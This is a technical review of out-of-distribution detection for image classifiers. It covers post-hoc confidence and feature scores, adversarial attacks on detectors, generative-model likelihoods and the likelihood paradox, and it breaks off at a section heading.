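# Generative models and outlier exposure for out-of-distribution detection

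## Out-of-distribution detection and how it is tested

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different distribution than a machine-learning model's training data. Much of the work concerns image classifiers, which have no built-in way to decline an answer. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a network trained to tell cats from dogs that is then given a picture of an aeroplane. The network has one output per animal and turns the two into probabilities that sum to one, so it answers "cat" or "dog" whatever the picture shows. It can even give that answer a high probability if the aeroplane shares the features that distinguish one animal from the other.

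Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise into a classifier of handwritten digits and found that its average confidence was 91%. They worried that classifiers could fail silently, for instance when a diagnostic model returns a firm diagnosis in a case that a doctor should have taken over. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is meant to catch such cases by running alongside the classifier, letting in-distribution (ID) inputs through and holding back the rest.

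*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) describes how neighbouring fields study nearly the same problem under other names and differ mostly in their test protocols. In open-set recognition, researchers train on some classes of a dataset and test on all of them. Novelty detection is the extreme case with a single known class, and anomaly detection allows for a few anomalies in the training data. OOD researchers usually take the outliers from a different dataset. In a typical experiment, they train a classifier on CIFAR-10 (50,000 small colour photographs in ten classes) and test whether a detector can separate new CIFAR-10 photographs from, say, the house numbers in the SVHN dataset.

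### Kinds of shift

The aeroplane is an example of semantic shift because it belongs to a class the model wasn't trained on, so every label the classifier can choose is wrong. In covariate shift, the classes are the same as in training and only their appearance changes, as in a cartoon of a cat or a noisy photo of a dog. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines covariate shift as a change in the input distribution that leaves the relation between input and label unchanged.

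Semantic shifts also differ in size. For the cat-dog classifier, a fox would be near-OOD because it closely resembles the training classes, while the aeroplane is far-OOD. The boundary is a matter of judgement. *Out-of-Distribution Data* (Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues, 2024) draws it by how close the unseen class is to a known one.

*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) argues that a detector should not reject the cartoon cat, since the correct label is still available and a good model ought to generalise to it. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as separate axes and says that detectors of both can be useful. A self-driving car needs to detect semantic shift when it encounters its first bicycle, but a warning could also help the first time it drives at night, because its accuracy will probably drop even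 though every object is familiar.

Images from another dataset usually differ from the training images in style as well as content, and *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports that a simple model of low-level image statistics detects covariate shift, such as a change in style, almost perfectly. A detector can therefore do very well on far-OOD tests by responding to style rather than to new classes.

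### Scores, thresholds and the two standard measures

Nearly every detector consists of a score and a threshold. The score $S(x)$ is a single number, usually defined so that a higher value means the input $x$ is more like the training data. The detector accepts $x$ as in-distribution (ID) if $S(x) \geq \lambda$ and rejects it otherwise. Practitioners set the threshold $\lambda$ using only ID data, commonly so that the detector accepts 95% of it.

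Accuracy is a poor way to compare such detectors. If one input in a hundred is an outlier, a detector that accepts everything is 99% accurate. Researchers mostly report two other numbers, which are easy to calculate by hand. Suppose five ID inputs have the scores 9.1, 8.2, 7.4, 6.3 and 3.2, and five OOD inputs have the scores below.

| OOD score | ID scores above it (of 5) | Accepted at threshold 3.2? |
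|---|---|---|
| 7.8 | 2 | yes |
| 5.0 | 4 | yes |
| 4.1 | 4 | yes |
| 2.5 | 5 | no |
| 1.2 | 5 | no |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, equals the probability that a random OOD input gets a more outlying score than a random ID input. There are 25 pairs here, and the ID input has the higher (less outlying) score in 2 + 4 + 4 + 5 + 5 = 20 of them, so the AUROC is 0.80. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A value below 0.5 means that OOD inputs tend to get less outlying scores than ID inputs. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't require a threshold.

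FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. ID is the positive class by convention, so an accepted outlier is a false positive. With five ID inputs, accepting four would only be 80%, so the threshold has to drop to 3.2 to accept all five. At that threshold the detector also accepts three of the five outliers, so FPR@95 is 60%.

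Most of the 60% FPR@95 comes from one ID input, which scored 3.2. If it had scored 5.5, FPR@95 would fall to 20%, while AUROC would rise only from 0.80 to 0.88. FPR@95 depends heavily on the worst-scoring few per cent of ID data, whereas AUROC averages over all the data, so the two metrics can rank detectors differently. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) reports an example. On a CIFAR-10 classifier with SVHN as the outliers, switching from one scoring function to another cut FPR@95 from 48.5% to 35.6% but lowered AUROC slightly, from 0.919 to 0.910.

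### The standard post-hoc scores

A post-hoc score is computed from a trained classifier without retraining it. Four such scores recur throughout the literature. Two use the logits, the raw class outputs $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$ that the network then converts into probabilities. The other two use the features, the vector of activations in the layer just before the logits.

The oldest is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel:

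$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_c \frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{f_i(x)}}$$

The maximum softmax probability is the classifier's confidence in its top answer. The noise example shows that this confidence means little on its own, but Hendrycks and Gimpel found that it still tends to be lower for outliers than for ID inputs. A detector needs only that difference. Li and colleagues still counted the score among the most competitive in 2025.

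The softmax discards information, though. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Take the cat-dog classifier with logits (10, 2) for one picture and (5, −3) for another: the gap is 8 both times, and so is the confidence, 0.9997. The energy score of Liu and colleagues keeps the overall level:

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = -E(x) = T \log \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{f_i(x)/T}$$

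With the temperature $T$ at 1, the two pictures now score about 10 and 5. Liu and colleagues show the same effect on real images. A CIFAR-10 photograph and an SVHN house number have softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11. ID inputs should have a higher level because ordinary classifier training raises the logit of the correct class on the training data.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, moved from the logits to the features. Write $z$ for the feature vector of $x$, $\mu_c$ for the mean feature vector of class $c$ in the training data, and $\Sigma$ for the covariance of the features around their class means, pooled over all classes. The score is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the closest class:

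$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = -\min_c \,(z - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu_c)$$

The inverse covariance rescales each direction by how widely ID features spread along it. If two uncorrelated directions have variances of 4 and 0.25, a displacement of 2 contributes 2²/4 = 1 along the first and 2²/0.25 = 16 along the second. The score is based on the assumption that each class forms a Gaussian cloud in feature space. Under that assumption, it equals the log density of the nearest cloud, up to constants. The full method of Lee and colleagues also adds a small perturbation to the input to raise the score, and combines scores from several layers of the network.

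Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, dropped the Gaussian assumption. They scale every feature vector to length one and measure the distance to the $k$-th closest training example:

$$S_{\text{kNN}}(x) = -\lVert \bar z - \bar z_{(k)} \rVert_2, \qquad \bar z = z / \lVert z \rVert_2$$

Here $\bar z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th nearest of the stored training vectors. Sun and colleagues used $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10 and $k = 200$ for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes.

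### Two alternatives

All four scores depend on what a network learned in order to tell the ID classes apart. That training does not force the network to represent what separates a cat from an aeroplane, which is the core of Li and colleagues' objection to the whole family of scores. Two other approaches change the training.

One way to detect out-of-distribution inputs is to model the training inputs. A generative model trained on images of cats and dogs learns what they look like without labels. Autoregressive models and normalising flows (networks that build a density out of simple invertible steps) give an explicit probability density $p(x)$, called the likelihood, and the natural detector rejects inputs with low likelihood. Other generative models give no density but allow an indirect test. An autoencoder compresses an image and rebuilds it, ideally rebuilding a dog well and an aeroplane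 badly. A generative adversarial network turns random vectors into images, so a detector can search for a vector whose image matches the input and reject the input if it finds no close match.

The other approach, outlier exposure, shows the model some outliers during training. These auxiliary outliers come from a source separate from the OOD test sets, since otherwise the test would only measure whether the detector recognises outliers it was trained on. For example, *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) took its outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection scraped from the web, after removing every image that also appears in CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The training loss usually rewards the classifier for spreading its probability evenly over the classes when it receives an outlier. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution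 Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) had objected that training on outliers looked intractable because there are infinitely many possible ones, whereas outlier exposure assumes that a sample of them is enough.

### The adversarial setting

An adversary can alter an input so that the detector wrongly accepts or rejects it. Chen and colleagues illustrate both attacks with a self-driving car. In an OOD attack, someone slightly changes an image of a mailbox so that the detector accepts it, and the classifier then labels it as one of the classes it knows, perhaps a stop sign. In an ID attack, someone slightly changes an image of a real stop sign so that the detector rejects it, and the car does not take the correct action.

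"Slight" means that the perturbation $\delta$ the attacker adds to the image changes no pixel by more than the perturbation budget $\epsilon$, or $\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \leq \epsilon$. Digital images usually store 256 brightness levels per colour channel, so $\epsilon = 8/255$ allows a change of up to eight levels. The budget has to be small enough that a perturbed mailbox is still obviously a mailbox, because otherwise the detector's output should change. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) argue in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* that 8/255 meets this condition on CIFAR-10, and they criticise earlier evaluations for stopping at budgets as small as 1/255.

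The standard way to search for a harmful perturbation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes as arguably the most widely used attack of the kind that relies on gradients. It repeats one update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{B_\epsilon(x)}\big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign} \nabla_{x^t} L(x^{t})\big)$$

$L$ is the quantity the attacker wants to increase. The sign of its gradient determines whether each pixel is made brighter or darker, $\alpha$ is the step size, and the projection $\Pi$ returns any pixel that has changed by more than the budget to the nearest allowed value. For their ten-step attack, Azizmalayeri and colleagues use a budget of 8 levels and a step of 2. Ignoring the random starting point that PGD normally adds, four steps in the same direction would bring a pixel from level 100 to 108. A fifth would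 bring it to 110, and the projection would return it to 108.

The attack's effect then depends on the choice of $L$. An attack on a classifier uses the classification loss, which rises as the network moves away from the correct label. An end-to-end attack on a detector uses the detector's own score, with $L = S$ to make an outlier look ordinary and $L = -S$ to make an ID input look strange. The two attacks can affect the detector differently. For example, a successful label attack on a dog may produce a very confident "cat" prediction, and a detector that relies on confidence will accept that input. For an outlier, the label attack has no clear goal because there is no correct label to move away from.

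Azizmalayeri and colleagues measured the difference on OSAD, an earlier defence whose developers had attacked only its classifier. OSAD's detection AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.813 under that kind of attack but 0.544, close to chance, under an end-to-end attack on the detector. Its classification accuracy was lower under the classifier attack (42%) than under the detector attack (78%).

The attacker's objective therefore has to change with the score. For MSP, *HALO* (2025), a paper on robust detection, describes the objective as making the class probabilities more even for ID inputs and less even for outliers. Some detectors are classifiers with an extra output for "none of the above", and *ATOM* (2020), a paper on training with carefully selected outliers, attacks these by minimising the probability of that output. It also includes an attack that needs no gradients, which makes 75 corrupted versions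 of each outlier and keeps the one that the detector scores as most like ID data.

Even a well-aimed attack can fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020), a strong PGD variant repeatedly got stuck on handwritten digits because its random starting points landed where the model's output was completely flat, leaving no gradient to follow. Because an attack only searches for the worst case, the error it finds is a lower bound on the true worst-case error. A certificate provides a proven upper bound that covers every perturbation within the budget.

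An evaluator can attack the ID inputs, the OOD inputs or both, though whether ID attacks should count is disputed. Azizmalayeri and colleagues note that attacking both effectively doubles the budget. No pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$, but detection depends on the gap between the two groups of scores, and attacking both groups narrows it from both sides. If the attacker can move any score in the worked example by 1.5, lowering the five ID scores reduces AUROC from 0.80 to 0.64, and so does raising the five OOD scores instead. Doing both reduces it to 0.52, the same as shifting one group by 3.

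AUROC can fall much further on real networks. Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked MSP on a vision transformer, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and a budget of 8/255. AUROC was 0.975 without an attack, 0.448 when only the ID images were perturbed, 0.172 when only the outliers were perturbed, and 0.002 when both were. An AUROC of 0.002 means that in almost every pair of one outlier and one CIFAR-10 image, MSP gave the outlier the higher ID score.

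## The case for feature-based scores and where they fail

Post-hoc scores take little work to add to a system that already works. A hospital with a trained diagnostic classifier can calculate the energy score from its logits, or store the class means and covariance of its features once and use them to compute Mahalanobis distances. The classifier's weights don't change, so its accuracy stays the same. The hospital also doesn't have to collect outliers or guess which kinds will turn up.

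### Results without retraining

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) compared 20 post-hoc scores under a single protocol in *OpenOOD v1.5*. They last revised the benchmark in December 2024, and Krumpl (2026) used it to study 56 ImageNet models in *One Model, Many Behaviors*. When CIFAR-10 is the ID data, the near-OOD images are objects of other classes from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and the far-OOD images are digits, textures and scenes. The largest test uses ImageNet-1K, which has 1.2 million training photographs in a thousand classes.

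Two scores in the table below are new here. ASH prunes and rescales the activations in a late layer before the network computes its logits. The relative Mahalanobis score subtracts a background term from each class distance:

$$S_{\text{rel}}(x) = -\min_c \,\big[d_c(z) - d_0(z)\big]$$

Here $d_c$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance to class $c$, and $d_0$ is the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training features. If all the classes have the same mean and spread along some direction, and that direction is uncorrelated with the others, it adds the same amount to both distances and cancels out.

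| Score (AUROC) | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.759 | 0.895 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.898 | 0.922 | 0.770 | 0.864 |
| kNN | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |

The networks are a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K. An AUROC of 0.957 on far-OOD ImageNet images is strong for a score that needs no retraining. The near-OOD figures are much weaker, partly because Zhang and colleagues classified an ImageNet outlier dataset as near-OOD if detectors did badly on it.

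No score ranks first on every test. ASH ranks first on both ImageNet-1K tests but 16th of 20 on near-OOD CIFAR-10. The nearest-neighbour score ranks first on near-OOD CIFAR-10 but 15th of 19 on near-OOD ImageNet-1K. Someone choosing a score for a new dataset therefore can't rely on its rank on other datasets.

The claim of "no outlier data" is also not fully true for scores with settings to tune. Zhang and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best AUROC on a small validation set of outliers, drawn from categories that don't appear in the test. The claim does hold for MSP, which has nothing to tune.

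By comparison, retraining can lower a classifier's accuracy. CSI, which changes the training but uses no outliers, reached only 61.6% accuracy on CIFAR-100, against 77.3% for the ordinary classifier. Some other methods avoid this loss, such as RotPred, which also trains the network to recognise rotations. It scored 0.927 on near-OOD CIFAR-10 and kept its accuracy at about 95%. On ImageNet-1K, Zhang and colleagues tested no methods that train on outliers. They found it hard to collect training outliers that don't overlap with the test outliers, and knew of no such method that had worked at that scale.

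Defenders can also point out that post-hoc scores tend to improve as the classifier improves. AugMix, a data-augmentation method designed for other purposes, raised the near-OOD AUROC of ASH on ImageNet-1K from 0.782 to 0.822 and the classifier's accuracy from 76.2% to 77.6%. Li and colleagues compared 54 pretrained models and found that, among those with lower or mid-range ImageNet accuracy, the AUROC of MSP rises almost linearly with that accuracy.

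Large pretrained networks give the best results. Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, used ViT-L/16, a large vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the outliers. The Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of 0.980, above the human benchmark of about 0.96 that he cites. In OpenOOD, the same score averaged a near-OOD AUROC of 0.587 across CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, using a ResNet-18 trained only on CIFAR-100. So the score can work very well if the features are good enough.

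Some of that advantage may come from having seen the outliers' classes before. Li and colleagues tested their models on ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from the larger ImageNet-21K collection whose classes don't overlap with those in ImageNet-1K. AUROC was much higher for models pretrained on ImageNet-21K, though their accuracy was hardly different. This gain is relevant if the outliers a system will meet also resemble something in its pretraining data, but it is weak evidence of how well the system would detect outliers that don't.

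### Why good features still miss outliers

A feature-based score can fail because the features don't separate outliers from ID inputs, or because they do but the score uses them badly. To measure both sources of error, Li and colleagues extracted features from four networks trained on ImageNet-1K (two ResNets and two vision transformers). They used ImageNet-OOD, textures, and iNaturalist's plant and animal photographs as outliers.

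To measure the first, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns to separate ID features from OOD features using labelled examples of both, which no real detector has. They argue that if the oracle still makes errors on held-out examples, the information isn't in the features and no feature-based score can recover it. The oracle did make errors, particularly on the harder outlier sets. They call this error, measured as one minus the oracle's AUROC, irreducible.

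Calling the error "irreducible" is somewhat too strong. The linear oracle can only separate the two groups with a flat boundary, and a curved boundary, such as the ellipsoid the Mahalanobis score fits around each class, might separate features that the oracle can't. Training a non-linear oracle on the same features would show how much of the error remains. Still, the linear oracle was trained on the same outliers it is tested on, so a score built without them seems unlikely to do better often.

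The second source of error is "irrelevant features". The Mahalanobis score adds up contributions from every direction in feature space, including the many that have nothing to do with a particular outlier. If the features of a class are Gaussian in $d$ dimensions, an ID input's squared distance from its class mean averages $d$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2d}$. An outlier that is ordinary in every direction but one, where it lies an extra five standard deviations out, has a squared distance about 25 higher. In 32 dimensions the standard deviation of the squared distance is 8, so the outlier stands out clearly, but in 512 dimensions it is 32, and an extra 25 is within the ordinary variation.

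Li and colleagues removed these directions by cheating in a different way. They ran a principal component analysis on the ID and OOD features together and kept the 32, 64, 128 or 256 leading components, whichever gave the best Mahalanobis AUROC for the outliers being tested. This raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average and, for the vision transformers, closed nearly the whole gap to the oracle.

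The best directions for detection depend on the outliers, which are unknown at training time. With the smaller vision transformer, the 32 components that were best for ImageNet-OOD improved detection of that dataset but made detection of textures and iNaturalist much worse. The relative Mahalanobis score is designed to discount irrelevant directions using only ID data. It helped on the ResNets, but on the vision transformers it made almost no difference or did slightly worse than the plain Mahalanobis score.

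A much smaller experiment shows the first problem most clearly. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on only three CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cats and trucks), which it classified with 95% accuracy. When they tested it on images of dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost completely with those of the cats, and the Mahalanobis AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance. A network can separate cats from aeroplanes and trucks by detecting something like fur or legs, which dogs also have.

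Three classes is an extreme case. A network trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet has to learn many finer distinctions, so fewer outliers should go undetected. Li and colleagues tested this with twelve models of increasing size. The largest, the ViT-G/14 version of DINOv2, is a vision transformer pretrained without labels on internet-scale data. Its irreducible error on ImageNet-OOD was still over 5%, meaning that even the oracle had an AUROC below 0.95. The best of six practical scores did worse than the oracle on every model. Increasing scale reduces the error from indistinguishable features, but only slowly on near-OOD images.

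### Switching to the logits

Scores based on logits can't recover information the features lack, because the network calculates its logits from those features. If a dog and a cat have the same feature vector, they have the same logits. Another problem is that logits measure uncertainty about which ID label is right. Li and colleagues distinguish this from uncertainty about whether the input is ID at all, and show that either can be high while the other is low.

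Many ID pictures from ImageNet are ambiguous because they contain objects from several classes, and a good classifier should spread its probability among those classes. When the ID data was limited to such pictures, logit-based scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

An outlier can also look unambiguous to a classifier. When a small network trained to tell cars from trucks was shown dogs, it classified them as trucks, as confidently as it did real trucks. Larger networks made a similar mistake with pictures of stripes, which logit-based scores couldn't distinguish from ID images. Across 14 models and three outlier sets, MSP had an average FPR@95 of 66.5%, and the other logit-based scores were all above 60%. The problem also occurs with text. BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, accepted at least 95% of the sentence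 pairs from a dataset based on image captions.

Combining the two kinds of score could help detect both outliers with unusual features but confident logits and those with ordinary features but unconfident logits. Li and colleagues tried the simplest combination, adding the normalised MSP and Mahalanobis scores. The sum detected textures better on some models but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. ViM, a more elaborate hybrid, wasn't consistently better either. Neither hybrid can help detect the dogs in the three-class experiment, because both signals fail on them.

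These failures occur on ordinary, unaltered photographs. The aggregate results are better than the worst examples, and an AUROC of 0.957 on far-OOD images could be quite useful in practice. A post-hoc score may well be the sensible choice for a detector that only has to catch grossly wrong inputs, but not when someone is deliberately trying to make the detector fail.

### Attacks on the score

Fort used an end-to-end attack on the strong ViT-L/16 detector described above to make 128 CIFAR-10 images look like CIFAR-100. The attack reduced the squared Mahalanobis distance of one aeroplane image from about 2,800 to about 600, below the typical CIFAR-100 distance of 1,000. The table gives the AUROC at a budget of 1/255, the smallest change in a pixel value an ordinary image file can store.

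| Score | AUROC without attack | AUROC at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.971 | 0.718 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.980 | 0.413 |
| MSP | 0.943 | 0.275 |
| CLIP with class names | 0.947 | below 0.10 |

The last row uses a different network, CLIP, which was trained to match images with text. Its score compares how well an image fits the names of the ID classes with how well it fits the names of the OOD classes. This detector needs no training on CIFAR, and it was the easiest to fool.

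Detection of far-OOD images was no more robust. With SVHN house numbers as the outliers, a change that no person would notice reduced the Mahalanobis AUROC from an almost perfect 0.994 to 0.345 and the relative Mahalanobis AUROC from 0.972 to 0.432.

The relative Mahalanobis score was the most robust to attack on CIFAR-10, and averaging the scores of two networks raised its AUROC under attack to 0.786. These figures are probably too favourable, because Fort used 30 steps of a simple sign-of-gradient attack with a step size he describes as arbitrary. A stronger attack could only lower AUROC, as the attack on MSP in the previous section did with eight times his budget.

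One of his results limits how widely the others apply. CIFAR images are 32×32 pixels and must be enlarged to 384×384 for ViT-L/16. In the main experiments he perturbed the enlarged images. When he perturbed the original 32×32 images instead, the Mahalanobis AUROC at 1/255 fell only to 0.931, and the relative score did slightly worse at 0.901. This comparison used only 32 images. An attacker who can alter only a small image file would therefore find the attack much harder than in the main experiments. However, cameras in cars and hospitals produce large images, so the high-resolution result is more relevant to most real systems.

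### Why small perturbations work

Post-hoc scores are vulnerable because they are differentiable functions of the input, at least almost everywhere. For a small perturbation $\delta$,

$$S(x + \delta) \approx S(x) + \delta^\top \nabla_x S(x)$$

If no entry of $\delta$ may exceed $\epsilon$, the attacker does best by moving every entry of the image by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction of the gradient's sign. To this approximation, the score then rises by $\epsilon \lVert \nabla_x S(x) \rVert_1$, where the norm is the sum of the absolute slopes. A colour image of 384×384 pixels has 442,368 entries. If the average absolute slope per entry were only 1, an $\epsilon$ of 1/255 would move the score by about 1,735, roughly the gap between the scores of typical CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 images on Fort's detector.

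This also explains the effect of resolution. When the attacker changes one pixel of the small image, the enlargement spreads that change over a block of pixels. Brightening some of those pixels raises the score and brightening others lowers it, so the effects partly cancel. An attacker with access to the large image can set each pixel separately.

For the Mahalanobis score, the chain rule shows where the slopes come from:

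$$\nabla_x S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = -2\, J(x)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu_c)$$

$J(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels, and $c$ is the nearest class. The inverse covariance makes the slope steepest along directions in which ID features vary little. In the earlier example with variances of 4 and 0.25, a displacement of 2 gives a slope of 1 along the wide direction and 16 along the narrow one. The outlier stands out because of its displacement along the narrow direction, which is also where the attacker gains most from a small change in the features.

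How easily the attacker can bring about that change depends on $J(x)$, which ordinary training does nothing to keep small around outliers. The training loss rewards correct labels on clean ID images. It doesn't directly constrain how quickly the features change when an attacker alters a picture of a house number, because the network wasn't trained on such pictures. Better features help separate clean images without necessarily reducing $J(x)$ around outliers, which fits with Fort's detector being both very accurate and very fragile.

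### When the attacker ignores the detector

Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, studied a different threat, in which the attack targets only the classifier's label on ID images. They checked whether 16 post-hoc detectors would flag the attacked images as outliers. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K, PGD with a budget of 4/255 changed the label of nearly every image.

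Against PGD, twelve of the 16 detectors had an AUROC below 0.06. The energy score had 0.001 and MSP had 0.041, so these detectors almost always rated the attacked image as more ID-like than a clean one. PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has flipped, which produces the confident wrong answers described earlier. DeepFool searches for the smallest change that flips the label, which leaves the image close to the boundary between classes, and MSP's AUROC against it was higher, at 0.608.

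By contrast, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.9995 under PGD, and the relative version reached 0.952. Lorenz and colleagues link this resilience to the covariance, which the other scores don't use in the same way. But the result is narrow. The Mahalanobis AUROC was 0.492 against DeepFool and 0.529 against a single-step gradient attack, both about chance. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the score's AUROC was 0.845 under PGD at 8/255.

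The 0.9995 also isn't evidence of robustness to an attacker who knows about the detector, because PGD did not constrain the features to stay close to a class mean. Fort targeted the Mahalanobis score and brought it down to 0.413 with a quarter of the budget, though on a different network and with outliers rather than ID images. The result also depends on how an attack's success is defined. In the ID attack described earlier, the attacker wins if the detector rejects the image, so by that standard flagging almost every perturbed image would be a near-total failure. Whether rejection is the right response depends on whether losing a valid input is worse for the system than acting on a wrong label.

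Generative models and outlier exposure require more training than any post-hoc score, so they need an advantage that justifies it. Can they detect outliers that a classifier's features don't distinguish from ID inputs, such as the dogs that looked like cats? Can they still detect them when an attacker optimises the image against their own score?

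## Detecting outliers by the likelihood of a generative model

In the three-class experiment, the classifier failed to detect the dogs because it only had to learn what separates cats from aeroplanes and trucks. In a generative model, every pixel contributes to the density $p(x)$, so an image that differs from the training data in any consistent way should have a lower likelihood, even if the difference would not help to tell the training classes apart.

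In 1994, Christopher Bishop proposed rejecting inputs to which a model assigns low density. Because this needs no labels, it also suits problems without classes. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, mention novelty detection in an unlabelled collection and next-frame prediction in video. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, give a mathematical reason to think this could work. A density must integrate to one, so training that raises it on some images must lower it on others.

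### How the models compute a likelihood

An autoregressive model, such as PixelCNN, goes through the image in a fixed order and predicts each value from the ones before it:

$$\log p(x) = \sum_{d=1}^{D} \log p(x_d \mid x_1, \dots, x_{d-1})$$

A colour image of 32×32 pixels has $D = 3{,}072$ values, each with 256 possible levels. A model that gave every level equal probability would need $\log_2 256 = 8$ bits per value. Researchers usually report the number of bits per dimension, $-\log_2 p(x)/D$, so fewer bits mean a higher likelihood.

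A normalising flow maps the image through an invertible function $f$ to a latent vector $z$ of the same size, whose density $p_Z$ is simple, usually a standard normal. The change-of-variables formula then gives the density of the image:

$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z(f(x)) + \log \left| \det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x} \right|$$

The second part, the volume term, corrects for stretching. If $z = 3x$ in one dimension, an interval of width 0.1 in $x$ becomes 0.3 wide in $z$ but holds the same probability, so the density at $x$ is three times the density at $z$.

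The determinant of a general 3,072×3,072 matrix is expensive to compute. Flows such as RealNVP and Glow avoid the cost with coupling layers, which leave one part of the input, $x_{\text{id}}$, unchanged and use it to shift and scale the rest:

$$y_{\text{change}} = \big(x_{\text{change}} + t(x_{\text{id}})\big) \odot e^{s(x_{\text{id}})}$$

A neural network computes $s$ and $t$. The layer is easy to invert because it leaves $x_{\text{id}}$ unchanged, and its log-determinant is the sum of the entries of $s$. Successive layers change different parts of the image.

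A variational autoencoder (VAE) draws a latent vector $z$ from a fixed distribution $p(z)$, the prior, and turns it into an image with a decoder $p(x \mid z)$. The exact likelihood is an average over every possible $z$, which is too costly to compute. An encoder $q(z \mid x)$ therefore proposes plausible latent vectors for the image and yields a lower bound:

$$\log p(x) \geq \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}[\log p(x \mid z)] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid x) \,\|\, p(z)\big)$$

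The first term measures how well the model rebuilds the image, as in an ordinary autoencoder. The second, a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the encoder's output distribution is from the prior. A VAE detector uses the bound, or a closer estimate from sampling, in place of the likelihood.

### The likelihood paradox

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa et al., 2018) trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and measured the likelihood it assigned to other images. Glow needed 3.386 bits per dimension for the training photographs, 3.464 for new CIFAR-10 photographs, and only 2.389 for the house numbers of SVHN, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Over 3,072 dimensions, the average gap between new photographs and house numbers is about 3,300 bits, which corresponds to a density $2^{3300}$ times as high for the house numbers.

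The same happened with greyscale images. Glow trained on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures, needed 2.958 bits for new clothing images and 1.833 for the handwritten digits of MNIST. A PixelCNN and a VAE also gave the outliers higher likelihoods on both pairs of datasets. Glow also gave SVHN higher likelihoods after training on celebrity faces (CelebA) or on ImageNet.

Serrà and colleagues reported that, with SVHN as the outliers, both Glow and PixelCNN++ had an AUROC of 0.083, far below chance. Newer flows still have this problem. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.026 for ResFlow on the same pair of datasets.

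Reversing the rule, so that the detector rejects high likelihoods, would make it fail on different outliers. Glow trained on CIFAR-10 assigns random noise a lower likelihood than any CIFAR-10 photograph, so the reversal would reduce the AUROC on noise from 1.000 to zero. Glow trained on SVHN assigns higher likelihoods to SVHN than to CIFAR-10, so the reversed rule would fail there too.

The paradox also does not seem to come from a badly fitted model. Nalisnick and colleagues averaged the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models and found nearly the same gap, and the order was wrong throughout training. Another ensemble method, WAIC, subtracts the variance of the log-likelihood across models from its mean, on the theory that the models should disagree about outliers. Ren, Liu and colleagues tried it with five models on FashionMNIST and MNIST and got an AUROC of 0.221 (*Likelihood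 Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, 2019).

### Simple images and predictable backgrounds

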